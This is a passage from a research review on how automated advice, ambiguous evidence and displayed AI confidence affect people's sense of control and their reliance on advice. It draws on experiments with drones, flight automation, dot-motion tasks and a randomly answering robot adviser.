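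Ratings and binding fell together in the flight simulator study. The average correlation between a participant's ratings and estimated delays was −0.84, although each correlation came from only four conditions. This may not show that binding measures agency, because the two measures could have changed for separate reasons. Automation openly reduced what participants did, which would lower their ratings, and it may also have weakened the link they perceived between the button and the result. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, also interprets the longer estimates as a weaker perception of cause and effect.

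Didion and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Their participants gave a computer instructions, which it then acted on. When an instruction was specific and its outcome meaningful, participants judged that they had caused the outcome but showed no binding for it. Because the two measures can differ in either direction, binding can't be used to correct people's ratings. Ratings are the better evidence of how users feel about an adviser, provided that users are asked about the right kind of control.

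### Advice that people can refuse

Bobby never made recommendations, so the closest evidence on advice comes from *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). In this study, military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack. Some cases were clear, while in others the cadets had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one.

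In the morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets also felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. The implicit measure of agency rose with moral difficulty, not with the presence of an AI. Le and colleagues found a different pattern with Bobby, where the same change lowered one measure and raised the other.

In a similar task by the same researchers, 36 cadets and officers read about a situation, saw an AI's recommendation in some blocks, and then decided (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*). They rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible), and the average was 69 with AI and 75 without it. They felt slightly less responsible when they had 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 (71 versus 73). So the advice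 had a small effect, and people still considered themselves largely responsible.

Feeling responsible is also different from feeling in control. An officer may be sure that the decision to attack was entirely their own and still feel that an adviser who recommended it shares the blame. The drop in rated responsibility is consistent with a drop in felt control over the decision, but it could also occur without one.

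Three online experiments with British shoppers came closer to measuring control over a decision. Participants imagined buying wine from a display of 18 bottles. Some read that an AI would recommend three bottles based on their past behaviour, so they could choose from those instead of examining all 18. In every experiment, this group felt less certain about their choice than the others did, by 0.4 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The third experiment, with 207 people, also measured perceived control, which averaged 4.1 with the AI and 4.9 without it. In a statistical analysis, the difference in control accounted for the difference in certainty.

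However, nobody in these experiments saw a recommendation or chose a bottle. Both groups looked at the same picture of 18 wines, and only the description differed. The ratings therefore measure how people expect to feel about a recommendation system, which may differ from how they feel after using one that works well. The description also leaves unclear whether the shopper could still buy one of the other 15 bottles. Participants who assumed the shopper could not would have been rating the loss of options as well as the effect of advice.

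### Choices that a machine imposes

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, directly studied the loss of options. They showed 274 people videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for example because of strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had seven seconds to choose what it should do. Everyone saw the same six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on the group, participants could select one, two, four or all six, and an AI had greyed out the rest. The correct action was always selectable, except in the tenth and last scenario, where every action led to a crash.

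People who could select only one action felt less autonomous than people in each of the other groups, and the researchers reported no differences between those with two, four and six options. The gap in autonomy ratings between people with one option and people with six grew from about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale after the first scenario to about 0.9 points after the ninth.

Part of this result is almost true by definition. One of the two questions about autonomy asked whether the available actions restricted participants so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. Someone with only one button to click could agree simply because it described the screen, whatever they felt. But participants with one option also found the work less meaningful than those with two or six, which is harder to explain this way.

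The group with one option saved the drone most often because the AI had left them only the correct action. Better performance went along with a stronger sense of control in the dot game, but here it did not make up for the lost choice. This is probably because people with only one available button could see that the success was not theirs, whereas the students in the dot game could believe it was.

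Among people who had at least two options, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions. This doesn't show that autonomy improves performance. Participants learned after each scenario whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes related findings from simpler tasks. In one experiment, people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives, less with fewer, and the least with only one. In another, people felt less agency when someone ordered them to perform an action than when they chose it freely. An order and a recommendation can have the same content, so the sense of agency may depend on whether the person is free to do something else.

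People may also care whether they have to receive advice. Faas and colleagues describe an experiment by de Vreede and coauthors in which some participants always had AI support and others decided each time whether to reveal it. Those who always had it performed better but felt less autonomous. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers who mostly entered data into an AI system and told applicants what it had decided. Some began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the decisions.

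The drone experiment had no condition in which the AI highlighted one action but left the other five available, which would have best separated the effect of advice from that of imposed choice. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the drop in autonomy came from being shown an action and how much from being unable to choose a different one.

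## Does unclear evidence lower the sense of control?

When a visitor's age is hard to judge, the doorkeeper hesitates between two answers. On the retrospective account, the feeling of control comes from comparing expected with actual results. The key and the door still work as usual, so there is little reason to expect the doorkeeper to feel less in control. On a second account, the feeling starts to form while a person is still choosing what to do, so the hesitation should lower it.

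### Ease of choosing

According to this prospective account, people feel more in control when an action is easy to choose, and they feel this before they know the result. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, base the account mainly on experiments with hidden hints. In one of these, by Wenke and coauthors, participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow on a screen. Just before that arrow appeared, another flashed too briefly to notice, pointing in either the same or the opposite direction. After each keypress, a coloured patch appeared, and its colour depended on whether the hidden arrow had agreed with the key. Participants later rated how much control they had over each colour, and gave higher ratings to the colours that followed agreeing arrows.

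The retrospective account can't explain this difference, since participants couldn't predict the colours any better after agreeing arrows than after opposing ones. But they responded faster after agreeing arrows, so perhaps they felt more in control because they noticed their own speed. Chambon and Haggard tested this by changing the timing so that agreeing arrows made people slower and less accurate. Participants still felt more control after agreeing arrows.

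The hidden arrows did not change how much control participants actually had over the colours. Chambon and colleagues therefore call the extra feeling of control an illusion, but they think it comes from a useful rule of thumb: people who know at once what to do usually also know what will happen next. The same rule could mislead the doorkeeper, because a hard-to-read face makes the choice difficult without reducing the doorkeeper's authority over the door.

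### Combining ease with results

*Sense of agency in health and disease*, a review, argues that signals from inside the person and from the situation jointly produce the sense of agency. Sidarus and colleagues identify three such signals in their computer game: how easily the player chose where to move, whether the box on the screen moved as the mouse did, and whether a symbol disappeared when the box touched it. They suggest that people rely more on the signals that are better guides to control in a given situation. For example, a beginner at darts who hits the bull's-eye may think it was luck, because they had no clear idea how to throw.

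Experimental results differ on when ease of choosing matters most. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment with hidden arrows in which easier choices raised control ratings only when the result was unexpected. In the computer game, difficult choices lowered ratings mainly when the box moved as expected.

Sidarus and colleagues explain this by how strongly each surprise indicates lost control. In the hidden-arrow experiment, the expected colour appeared only 67 percent of the time, so an unexpected colour was weak evidence of lost control, and participants relied instead on how easy the choice had felt. A box that doesn't follow the mouse is strong evidence and can outweigh everything else. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They also mention a simpler possibility, that ratings were already so low when the box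 didn't follow the mouse that they had little room to fall further.

### Three ways to make a choice harder

Sidarus and colleagues recruited a new group of students for each of their three experiments. Each student played every version of the 30-second game six times. In half the games, the computer added a wave-like drift to the box's movements, so the box no longer followed the mouse accurately. The table shows the average drops, in points on a 100-point scale.

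| What made choosing harder | Students analysed | Drop in rated control | Drop in rated performance | Drop in rated control from the drifting box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise over the symbols | 23 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 49.6 |
| More shades close to mid-grey | 24 | 1.3 (not significant) | 3.0 | 37.9 |
| Conflicting letters in a third of the groups | 22 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 31.5 |
| Conflicting letters in two thirds of the groups | 22 (same students) | 6.7 | 8.1 | 31.5 (same comparison) |

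The box's drift affected players' sense of control far more than any difficulty in choosing did, even after the researchers made the box easier to steer in the second and third experiments. This makes sense because the drift took away some of the players' real control, while the noise, shades and letters only made it harder to decide where to go.

In the noise experiment, adding noise lowered rated control by 9.5 points when the box followed the mouse and by 2.7 when it drifted. Players also thought they had played worse with noise, which could have made them feel less in control. Adjusting for these performance ratings left a drop of about 5 points when the box followed the mouse. So worse performance seems to explain only part of the effect, though the adjustment depends on players having judged their own performance well.

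The second experiment is the most similar to the case of a visitor who looks exactly 21. Players had to catch light grey circles and avoid dark ones, or the reverse. In the easier games, half of the circles were very light or very dark and a sixth were close to mid-grey. In the harder games, these proportions were swapped.

Ambiguity lowered rated control only when the box followed the mouse, and then by 3.3 points. When the box drifted, ratings were 0.7 points higher in the more ambiguous games, which is statistically no different from zero. The small drop is relevant to a doorkeeper whose door opens reliably, because the box that followed the mouse is the better comparison. But once the researchers adjusted for how well players thought they had done, ambiguity had no reliable average effect on rated control, and its effect no longer differed reliably between the box that followed the mouse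 and the one that drifted.

A further analysis found that ambiguity affected cautious players' sense of control more than other players', even after the adjustment. Cautious players mostly caught circles they were sure about, so their lower ratings in ambiguous games probably did not come from making many uncertain decisions. They may have felt less in control because ambiguous games had fewer easy circles to catch, or because they acted less often. They differed from the other players mainly in the easier games, where they felt more in control, so clear evidence may have raised their sense of control rather than ambiguous evidence lowering it.

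Sidarus and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle how doubt about a single decision affects the sense of agency. A player could let a mid-grey circle fall past, but a doorkeeper has to let the visitor in or turn them away.

In the third experiment, players rated their control lower when the outer letters conflicted with the middle one in a third of the groups. When that share rose to two thirds, performance got worse still, but rated control did not reliably fall further. The researchers conclude that people notice that something is interfering with their choices without tracking how much. However, the drop in control was no longer reliable after adjusting for rated performance, so the players may have felt less in control because they thought they were playing badly.

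### Evidence that difficulty raises agency

One research team found the opposite of what the prospective account predicts. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants had to avoid an obstacle, sometimes with an automated system choosing the direction for them. According to Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, participants' sense of agency unexpectedly rose as the task got harder, as did "control used", their reports of how many mental resources they had put into the task.

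Effort could explain the rise. Someone carrying a full tray across a crowded room uses a lot of control but may feel they have very little. *Control used and control felt* (2019) separated the two by having students click on targets of different sizes. One group rated how much of their total control they had used, and another rated how much in control they felt. As the targets got smaller, the first group's ratings went up and the second group's went down. A second experiment found a similar pattern when the difficulty came from conflicting responses. If the 2022 measure of agency partly reflected effort, its rise doesn't contradict the results of the computer game or show that difficult decisions make people feel more in control.

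Effort might also strengthen the feeling of having caused something. Minohara, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Strength of Intentional Effort Enhances the Sense of Agency*, gave participants buttons that needed different amounts of force. They were more likely to credit themselves with an effect after pressing a stiffer button, but only when the link between the press and the effect was unreliable. However, pushing hard is different from being unsure which answer is right, and mental effort does not seem to work the same way. Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, cite one experiment in which physical effort strengthened temporal binding and another in which binding was weaker when people were remembering eight letters than when they were remembering two.

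The choice of measure is another possible explanation, since Sidarus and colleagues used only ratings while the 2022 experiment also used binding. Van den Bussche and colleagues tried both measures on nearly the same task. Participants pressed a key for the middle digit in a row, such as 22222 or 33233, and a coloured circle appeared 0.5 to 1.25 seconds later. In the first experiment, with 60 people, conflicting digits made no difference to binding. In the second, 58 people rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt they had caused the circle to appear. In the blocks where one type of row was more common, the average rating was 5.6 after conflicting digits and 5.5 after matching ones.

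The difference in ratings was tiny, and it was not significant when the researchers pooled all the blocks. But it went in the opposite direction from the result in the computer game, which also used ratings. Whether a study measured ratings or binding therefore can't by itself explain why the results disagree.

The wording of the question may matter more. Van den Bussche and colleagues asked participants whether they had caused the circle, while earlier experiments that found lower agency after conflict asked how much control participants had over it. A doorkeeper who studies a difficult face for a long time may be especially aware that the decision was theirs, but feel little control over whether it is correct. The longer wait before the circle could also have given participants time to see a difficult response as an achievement. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by changing only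 the question or only the delay.

Differences between the tasks might matter too. The computer game collected one rating after 30 seconds of continuous movement, while the other experiments measured agency over individual keypresses. But the task alone probably can't explain the rise in the 2022 experiment, because the rise did not recur in a follow-up with a very similar task. Vantrepotte and colleagues analysed 34 people who had to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and press a key to avoid it. When they chose for themselves, they were right on 94 percent of easy trials and 67 percent of hard ones. Across all trials, average confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale as the task got harder, but difficulty had no significant overall effect on binding.

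The original rise may therefore have been a chance result, or it may depend on a detail that changed between the experiments. Participants in the follow-up did not rate how much control they felt, so it can't show whether the harder trials lowered that feeling. A small drop in rated control is the better-supported expectation when evidence is hard to read. The strongest support comes from visual noise, and the support from ambiguous categories is much weaker.

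### Decisions made with advice

Players in the computer game judged the symbols themselves, without an adviser. The experiments can therefore show something about how unclear evidence affects people before advice arrives, but not about how they feel after receiving it. Players also rated the game as a whole, not whether each decision felt like their own.

The effect may also extend from continuous games to separate choices. In *Rational choices elicit stronger sense of agency in brain and behavior* (Yavuz, Bonicalzi and colleagues, 2025), 53 people repeatedly chose between two coloured balls. Each colour was worth between one and four points, and every choice had a 50 percent chance of winning those points. Participants rated their control over the outcome higher when the balls differed in value than when they were identical. Having a reason to prefer one option seems to increase felt control,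 and a face that fits both answers gives the doorkeeper little reason to prefer either. The comparison is imperfect because a person can't choose wrongly between identical balls, but the doorkeeper can be wrong about whether the visitor is over 21.

On the prospective account, clear advice could restore some of the lost sense of control by making the choice easier, much as a hidden arrow does when it points to the same choice. But people don't notice hidden arrows, so they can mistakenly credit themselves for the ease. The doorkeeper can see the recommendation and so knows where the help came from.

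Visible hints can have the opposite effect. Van den Bussche and colleagues describe an experiment by Damen and coauthors in which people felt more agency after acting against a visible hint than after following it. A doorkeeper might similarly feel most in control when overruling the program. But the hints in that experiment carried no information about a correct answer, so participants lost nothing by ignoring them. A doorkeeper who overrules a good program is more likely to be wrong.

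Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that uncertainty prevents people who act alone on a hard task from forming a reliable sense of agency, and that a system with well-calibrated confidence helps them form one. Their suggestion fits the idea that advice can make up for unclear evidence, but it is harder to reconcile with their own finding that agency rose with difficulty. Their participants also sometimes had to accept the system's choice, whereas people receiving advice can reject it.

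## Does an unclear recommendation lower the sense of control?

Vague advice could raise or lower the sense of control. If clear advice strengthens it by making a choice easier, "possibly under 21" should help less than "under 21", because the doorkeeper still hesitates over the face. But a vague suggestion leaves the doorkeeper more to decide, so they may feel more strongly that the decision was their own. Both effects could occur together, because feeling that a decision is one's own differs from feeling able to get it right.

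The closest experiments did not compare vague wording with plain wording. They compared a system that displayed its confidence with one that did not.

### A system that displays its confidence

*Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* reports the first of two experiments by the same team, in which a computer sometimes chose how to avoid an obstacle. When participants could see the computer's confidence level, they had a stronger sense of agency, felt more confident and performed better. They also reported using less mental effort.

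The researchers wanted to restore some of the agency that people lose when they work with automation. Displayed confidence was associated with a stronger sense of agency, but participants' sense of agency also seems to have been stronger when the computer made the decision for them. It is therefore unclear whether displayed confidence made up for any loss.

In the second experiment, published in 2023, Vantrepotte and colleagues added systems of different reliability. At the start of each trial, participants read whether they or the computer would choose the direction. A cloud of dots then appeared for 0.8 seconds, some of them drifting together to the left or right. Participants had to avoid the drifting dots by pressing one of two arrow keys. On half of the trials they picked the key themselves, and on the other half the computer marked a key with a red square and they had to press it.

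On half of the trials, the screen also showed the system's confidence in each direction, for example 80 for left and 20 for right. A tone followed the keypress, and participants estimated the delay between the two as 250, 750 or 1,250 milliseconds. They then rated their confidence that the choice was correct. If the computer had chosen, they also rated how far they agreed with it. A tick or a cross then showed whether the choice was right.

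Each person completed 432 trials over two days, 144 with each of three systems. The researchers designed one system to be worse at the task than the average participant, one to be about as good, and one to be better. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34, excluding those whose estimates hardly followed the real delays.

The table shows how much participants underestimated the delay, in milliseconds, so larger numbers mean stronger temporal binding. Four of the figures appear in the published results, and the other six can be calculated from the overall averages because each condition had the same number of trials.

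| Trials | Confidence shown | Confidence withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose | 153 | 121 |
| System chose | 147 | 156 |
| Low-reliability system | 184 | 134 |
| Medium-reliability system | 146 | 147 |
| High-reliability system | 121 | 134 |

The paper's abstract reports a stronger sense of agency with the system that showed its confidence, but showing confidence had no significant overall effect. Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 150 milliseconds when they saw the confidence figures and 138 milliseconds when they did not. The system's reliability affected binding only when confidence was visible, and binding was then strongest with the system that was wrong most often. Binding was also stronger for choices that the computer imposed, but only when confidence was hidden.

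Vantrepotte and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. It was 0.22 for the overall effect of reliability, 0.10 for the interaction between reliability and whether confidence was shown, and 0.31 for the interaction between who chose and whether confidence was shown.

### Does binding measure control here?

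Vantrepotte and colleagues predicted that a less reliable system would strengthen the sense of agency, because people have to put more mental effort into a task when they can't count on help. They think people use the displayed figures to judge when that effort is needed, which would explain why reliability mattered only when the figures were visible.

Other parts of the data don't fit this explanation well. People presumably had to work hardest when they chose by themselves without any figures, yet binding in that condition was among the weakest in the table. Hard trials should also have produced stronger binding than easy ones, but overall they did not. In the 2022 experiment, displayed confidence went with more agency but less reported effort.

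A larger problem is that, if the effort explanation is right, the binding results provide little evidence about felt control. In their discussion, the researchers suggest that binding reflects the resources people think they should invest, and that the system's acceptability, rather than binding, relates directly to how much control people feel. They had deliberately left out ratings of control, because people might adjust them to look good, and because people who had just reported feeling in control might then rate the system as more acceptable.

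Participants found the low-reliability system least useful, even though it produced the strongest binding. On an acceptability scale from "not at all" to "completely", they rated its usefulness at 45, compared with 55 for medium reliability and 67 for high. They also rated systems that displayed their confidence as somewhat more useful than those that didn't (59 versus 54). The low-reliability system's rating doesn't show that people felt less in control with it, since someone can find a system useless and feel fully in charge while ignoring it.

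### Orders, advice and no advice

The effect of withholding the confidence figures depended on who chose. When the computer chose, participants saw its choice and had to carry it out whether or not the confidence figures were shown. Unlike these participants, the doorkeeper can refuse.

When participants chose for themselves, the figures were the only advice they received. A participant who saw 80 for left and 20 for right knew which direction the system favoured but could still press the other key. People made some use of the figures. They were right on 82 percent of these trials with them and 79 percent without them, though the improvement was significant only with the most reliable system.

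The first row of the table is therefore the best available comparison between deciding with advice that can be refused and deciding alone. Binding was 32 milliseconds stronger with advice, which would fit the idea that advice supports the sense of agency by making a choice easier. But the published results don't include a separate test of this difference. Participants also never chose freely after seeing a plain "left" or "right", so the effect could come from the recommendation, the confidence attached to it, or both.

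This also weakens the finding that reliability mattered only when confidence was visible. On half of the trials without confidence figures, participants chose alone, so the system's reliability could hardly have affected those trials. Averaging them with the imposed choices would have diluted any effect of reliability on the imposed choices.

### No confidence and low confidence

A recommendation without a confidence figure is unclear in a different way from one with a low figure. If a program suggests "under 21" and gives no figure, the doorkeeper has to judge from its record how far to trust it. If it suggests "under 21" with 55 percent confidence, the doorkeeper learns that this particular answer is close to a guess and that they should rely mostly on their own judgement.

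The experiments by Vantrepotte and colleagues mainly compared showing confidence figures with showing none. They did not separately test whether people felt less agency after seeing 55 than after seeing 95. The displayed confidence matched how often each system was right, so the low-reliability system should generally have shown lower numbers, and binding was strongest when people could see those numbers. If anything, this indirectly suggests that less confident advice went with stronger binding. But the same system also made more mistakes, and participants learned of each one from the feedback, so the mistakes could also explain the stronger binding.

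Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, asked people directly and found the opposite effect of reliability. In their third experiment, 51 students watched a computer inflate a balloon on a screen. They earned more the larger it got, but nothing if it burst before they pressed a key to stop. On some trials, the word "warning" flashed for a tenth of a second when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. Before each balloon, participants learned how reliable the warning system was, and it gave a warning 80, 50 or 20 percent of the time.

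After each balloon, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the inflation. The average was 3.9 with the most reliable system, 3.7 with the middle one and 3.5 with the least reliable. The differences were consistent across people (partial eta squared = 0.32) but smaller than half a point.

A missing warning is a kind of unclear advice, and what a participant can infer from it depends on how reliably the system gives warnings. Suppose that balloons are equally likely to burst at any point between 20 and 80 pumps, that warnings come exactly halfway to the bursting point, and that a balloon has reached 30 pumps without one. Ignoring the missing warning, there is a 60 percent chance that the balloon is already past halfway. If the system gives warnings 80 percent of the time, the missing warning lowers that chance to 23 percent. If it gives them 20 percent of the time,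 the chance is still 55 percent, so the participant can infer almost nothing from the missing warning.

Participants with the more reliable system therefore had more real control over their earnings, and their ratings may have reflected this. They pumped the balloons that didn't burst 37 times on average, compared with 32 times with the least reliable system, without bursting more balloons. As in the dot game, better results may also have made people feel more in control. The experiment varied the quality of the warnings, but participants always knew how reliable the system was, so it didn't test how people respond to a source of unknown quality.

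Chen and Zhang think their results differ from those of Vantrepotte and colleagues because the two systems made different types of error. Their own system missed warnings, whereas they say the earlier one gave false alarms, which would force people to check it more carefully. But the earlier system picked left or right and was either correct or incorrect, so "false alarm" doesn't describe its errors well. The difference in measures is a simpler explanation. One team asked people how much control they felt, and the other inferred agency from estimates of time. These two methods have disagreed before, even within a single experiment.

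### Systems that announce or explain their actions

A system can indicate clearly what it will do without indicating how confident it is. In two experiments, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018), in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, had people supervise simulated aircraft and receive messages about what the system would do next. The messages improved performance and acceptance of the system. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a later review by members of the same research group, adds that the messages also improved the sense of control. The review attributes this to supervisors being able to connect the system's planned action with what then happens, when automation often sets off chains of events they can't predict.

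Acceptance alone would be poor evidence that people feel in control. *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) measured acceptance by how readily people delegated control to an artificial agent, and found that they delegated more when the agent shared its intentions. People who accept a system in this sense are giving up control, which they may do because they feel secure about the overall result or because they no longer mind who decides.

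The messages in the aircraft task also differ from advice in their purpose. A supervisor who reads that the system is about to turn left can prepare for the turn, whereas a doorkeeper who reads the recommendation "under 21" still has to decide whether to believe it.

Explanations might help with this second problem. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested two kinds of explanation in a simulated self-driving car. Proximal explanations describe what the car is doing at the moment, such as changing lanes, and distal explanations describe its wider goal, such as reaching an exit. Participants received one kind, both, or neither. They rated their control lower when the AI assisted than when they controlled the car themselves, but explanations restored some of their sense of control, especially when they received both kinds.

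Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) report on a driving experiment in an earlier conference poster, *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*. An implicit measure of agency was also highest when the car explained both levels. Houdoyer (2026), in a doctoral thesis with the same main title as the preprint, likewise concludes that explanations partly restore agency. The three sources probably describe overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

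In the preprint's most relevant result, some participants declared what they wanted the car to do, and explanations restored less of their sense of control when it did something else. This makes sense, because explaining why the car went left doesn't give the driver the right turn they asked for, and may make it more obvious that the decision wasn't theirs. A doorkeeper who disagrees with the program can overrule it, so a good explanation might be more helpful to them. For instance, it could show that the program relied on a feature the doorkeeper had already considered, making it easier to reject the suggestion with confidence.

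### Separating unclear evidence from unclear advice

The confidence figures in the moving-dots task were calibrated to the difficulty of the trial. When the dots were hard to read, the system was right less often and displayed lower confidence, so cue ambiguity and recommendation ambiguity rose and fell together.

A program might suggest "possibly under 21" for blurred photographs and "under 21" for sharp ones. If doorkeepers feel less in control after "possibly", the cause could be the wording or the blur. To tell which, an experimenter would also need to pair vague advice with sharp photographs and clear advice with blurred ones. Comparing easy with hard trials in the moving-dots experiment can't replace these missing combinations.

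An experimenter could create them without making the program's confidence misleading by giving the program evidence of its own, such as a passport scan that the doorkeeper can't see. The program could then justifiably give a confident answer when the scan was sharp but the visitor's face was in shadow, and a vague one when the face was clear but the scan was smudged. Each kind of answer could be equally reliable whether the face was clear or not.

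*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure that could be adapted to study this question. Participants judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and state how likely they are to be right. They then see a virtual agent's judgement and confidence next to their own. Across seven blocks, they work with seven agents that behave differently. Because participants answer before they see the advice, the procedure can also measure how much they rely on it.

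It would need to add a question about control after the final answer, or preferably two, one about how far the decision was the participant's own and one about how much control they had over getting it right. Vague advice might raise the first rating and lower the second, and a single question about "control" would hide this. No published experiment appears to have asked either question while varying the ambiguity of the evidence and the ambiguity of the recommendation separately.

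## Do people follow automated advice more when the evidence is unclear?

A doorkeeper who can barely see a visitor's face should rely more on a program that has a better view. In experiments that varied how hard the evidence was to read, people mostly did rely more on advice when they needed it, though often less than they should have. In other researchers' experiments, people often followed an adviser that was worthless or nearly always wrong. What people knew about the adviser may explain much of the difference between these results.

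### Harder images and larger crowds

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave students an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time and told them its accuracy. In one experiment the students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and in the others they judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On their own, they were right on about 95 percent of the easy clouds and 52 percent of the hard ones. The algorithm was equally accurate on both.

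Students would do best to follow the algorithm on every hard cloud and ignore it on every easy one. With equal numbers of each, this strategy gives about 83 percent correct, compared with 70 percent for always following the algorithm and 74 percent for never following it.

In one experiment, 162 students had to press a key and wait one second to see an algorithm's recommendation. They asked for it on about 8 percent of easy clouds. On hard clouds, they asked for it 40 percent of the time if they had practised on hard clouds and 30 percent if they had not. They were right on 67 percent of the hard clouds where they asked and 59 percent of those where they did not. So the students knew when the algorithm was useful, but used it on fewer than half of the trials where it would have helped.

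Liang and colleagues then tried to correct this with 65 new students. They told half the students that using the algorithm could get 70 percent of the hard clouds right, and repeated this after each block. These students asked for advice on 56 percent of hard clouds and the others on 47 percent, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that some students wanted to improve their own skill or compete with the algorithm, and that the delay may have discouraged others. The delay can't be the whole explanation, because students in the earlier experiments saw recommendations automatically and still got only about 60 percent of the hard images right when one appeared.

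People also give more weight to numerical advice when a task is harder. In the three crowd experiments of *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, participants estimated how many people were in photographs showing between 15 and 5,000 people. Each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one. In the first experiment, the weight of advice was 0.08 to 0.15 higher for hard photographs, depending on the analysis. This increase was about 0.04 larger when the researchers labelled the advice as coming from an algorithm instead of from 5,000 other people.

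In the first two of these experiments, the advice was always the correct number, so nobody could rely on it too much, and any weight below 1 made the final estimate worse. Participants didn't know this, but they had good reason to give advice more weight on hard photographs if they expected their own errors to grow faster than the adviser's. They had no figures for the adviser's accuracy, so we can't tell from these experiments how large the increase should have been.

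In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Overall, participants gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight when told it came from a crowd and about 0.14 less when told it came from an algorithm. The published coefficients suggest that most of this discount disappeared on hard photographs. That would make sense, because anyone can see that a picture of 15 people doesn't show 30, but few people can tell a crowd of 3,000 from one of 6,000. Unclear evidence makes good advice more valuable, but it also makes bad advice harder to recognise.

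A more recent experiment is harder to interpret. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) asked 52 people which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then saw the choice of an adviser, labelled as either another participant or a computer algorithm, and could change their own. The adviser disagreed with 36 percent of their choices, and they reversed 30 percent of those. They reversed more often when the algorithm disagreed with them, although the two advisers were equally accurate.

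The advisers performed about as well as the participants. When two equally good judges disagree, each is right about half the time, so an ideal participant would switch to the adviser's answer in about half of the disagreements, choosing those where they felt least sure. Participants switched in 30 percent, which suggests that they relied on the adviser somewhat too little. Switching more often would have helped only if they had picked the right cases.

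Colombatto and Fleming report that people reversed their choices more often on harder trials, mainly when their first choice was wrong. But they describe measuring difficulty by how visible the pattern was, with higher numbers for easier trials. With that coding, their positive coefficient means that people reversed more often on *easier* trials. This is also possible because someone who overlooked a fairly visible pattern may realise the mistake once an adviser points to the other patch. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence about difficulty, though it does show that people mostly kept their own answers.

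In both studies in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people also gave more weight to their own information than to advice from humans or AI.

### A robot that answered at random

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as depending on how people weigh their confidence in a system against their confidence in themselves. If so, people who doubt themselves might follow a bad adviser because they have no reason to doubt the adviser more than themselves.

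In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people responded to an adviser that deserved no weight. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The evidence was unclear because the photographs had gone by too quickly, and looking longer at the repeated photograph didn't help.

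After the participant answered, a robot gave its own answer. Participants could then change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decisions were up to them. It couldn't actually process the images. It disagreed with the participant on half of the 12 targets, whether or not the participant was right, and nobody learned the correct answers during the task.

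| Result | 135 university students | 423 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72 percent | 65 percent |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58 percent | 67 percent |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 54 percent | 41 percent |
| Change in confidence after the robot agreed and the participant kept the answer | +16 points | +16 points |
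| Change in confidence after the robot disagreed and the participant kept the answer | −9 points | −8 points |
| Change in confidence after the robot disagreed and the participant switched | About 0 | +4 points |

This is clear over-reliance, because someone who knew that the robot answered at random would have ignored it every time. It extended to the simulated killings, where participants who disagreed with the robot went against their first identification in 62 percent of missile decisions in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. They were more willing to change an answer from enemy to ally, and so give up an attack, than from ally to enemy.

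It is less clear that participants reasoned badly. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed something was wrong, since the robot disagreed with them half the time. But if a participant thinks they are right on 60 percent of the 12 targets, they would expect a perfect robot to agree with them on about 7 and a random one on 6. Someone who is unsure of their own answers can't learn much from such a small difference. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Switching was reasonable if they believed the robot was better, though they had little support for that belief because the robot had never shown that it was any good.

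The experiments also don't establish that ambiguity caused the high reversal rates, since all the targets came from the same difficult task. The best evidence that it might have is that people who switched their answer after a disagreement had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, while those who kept theirs had started at 66 or 67. This fits the idea that doubt makes people more receptive to advice, but testing it directly would require making some targets clearer.

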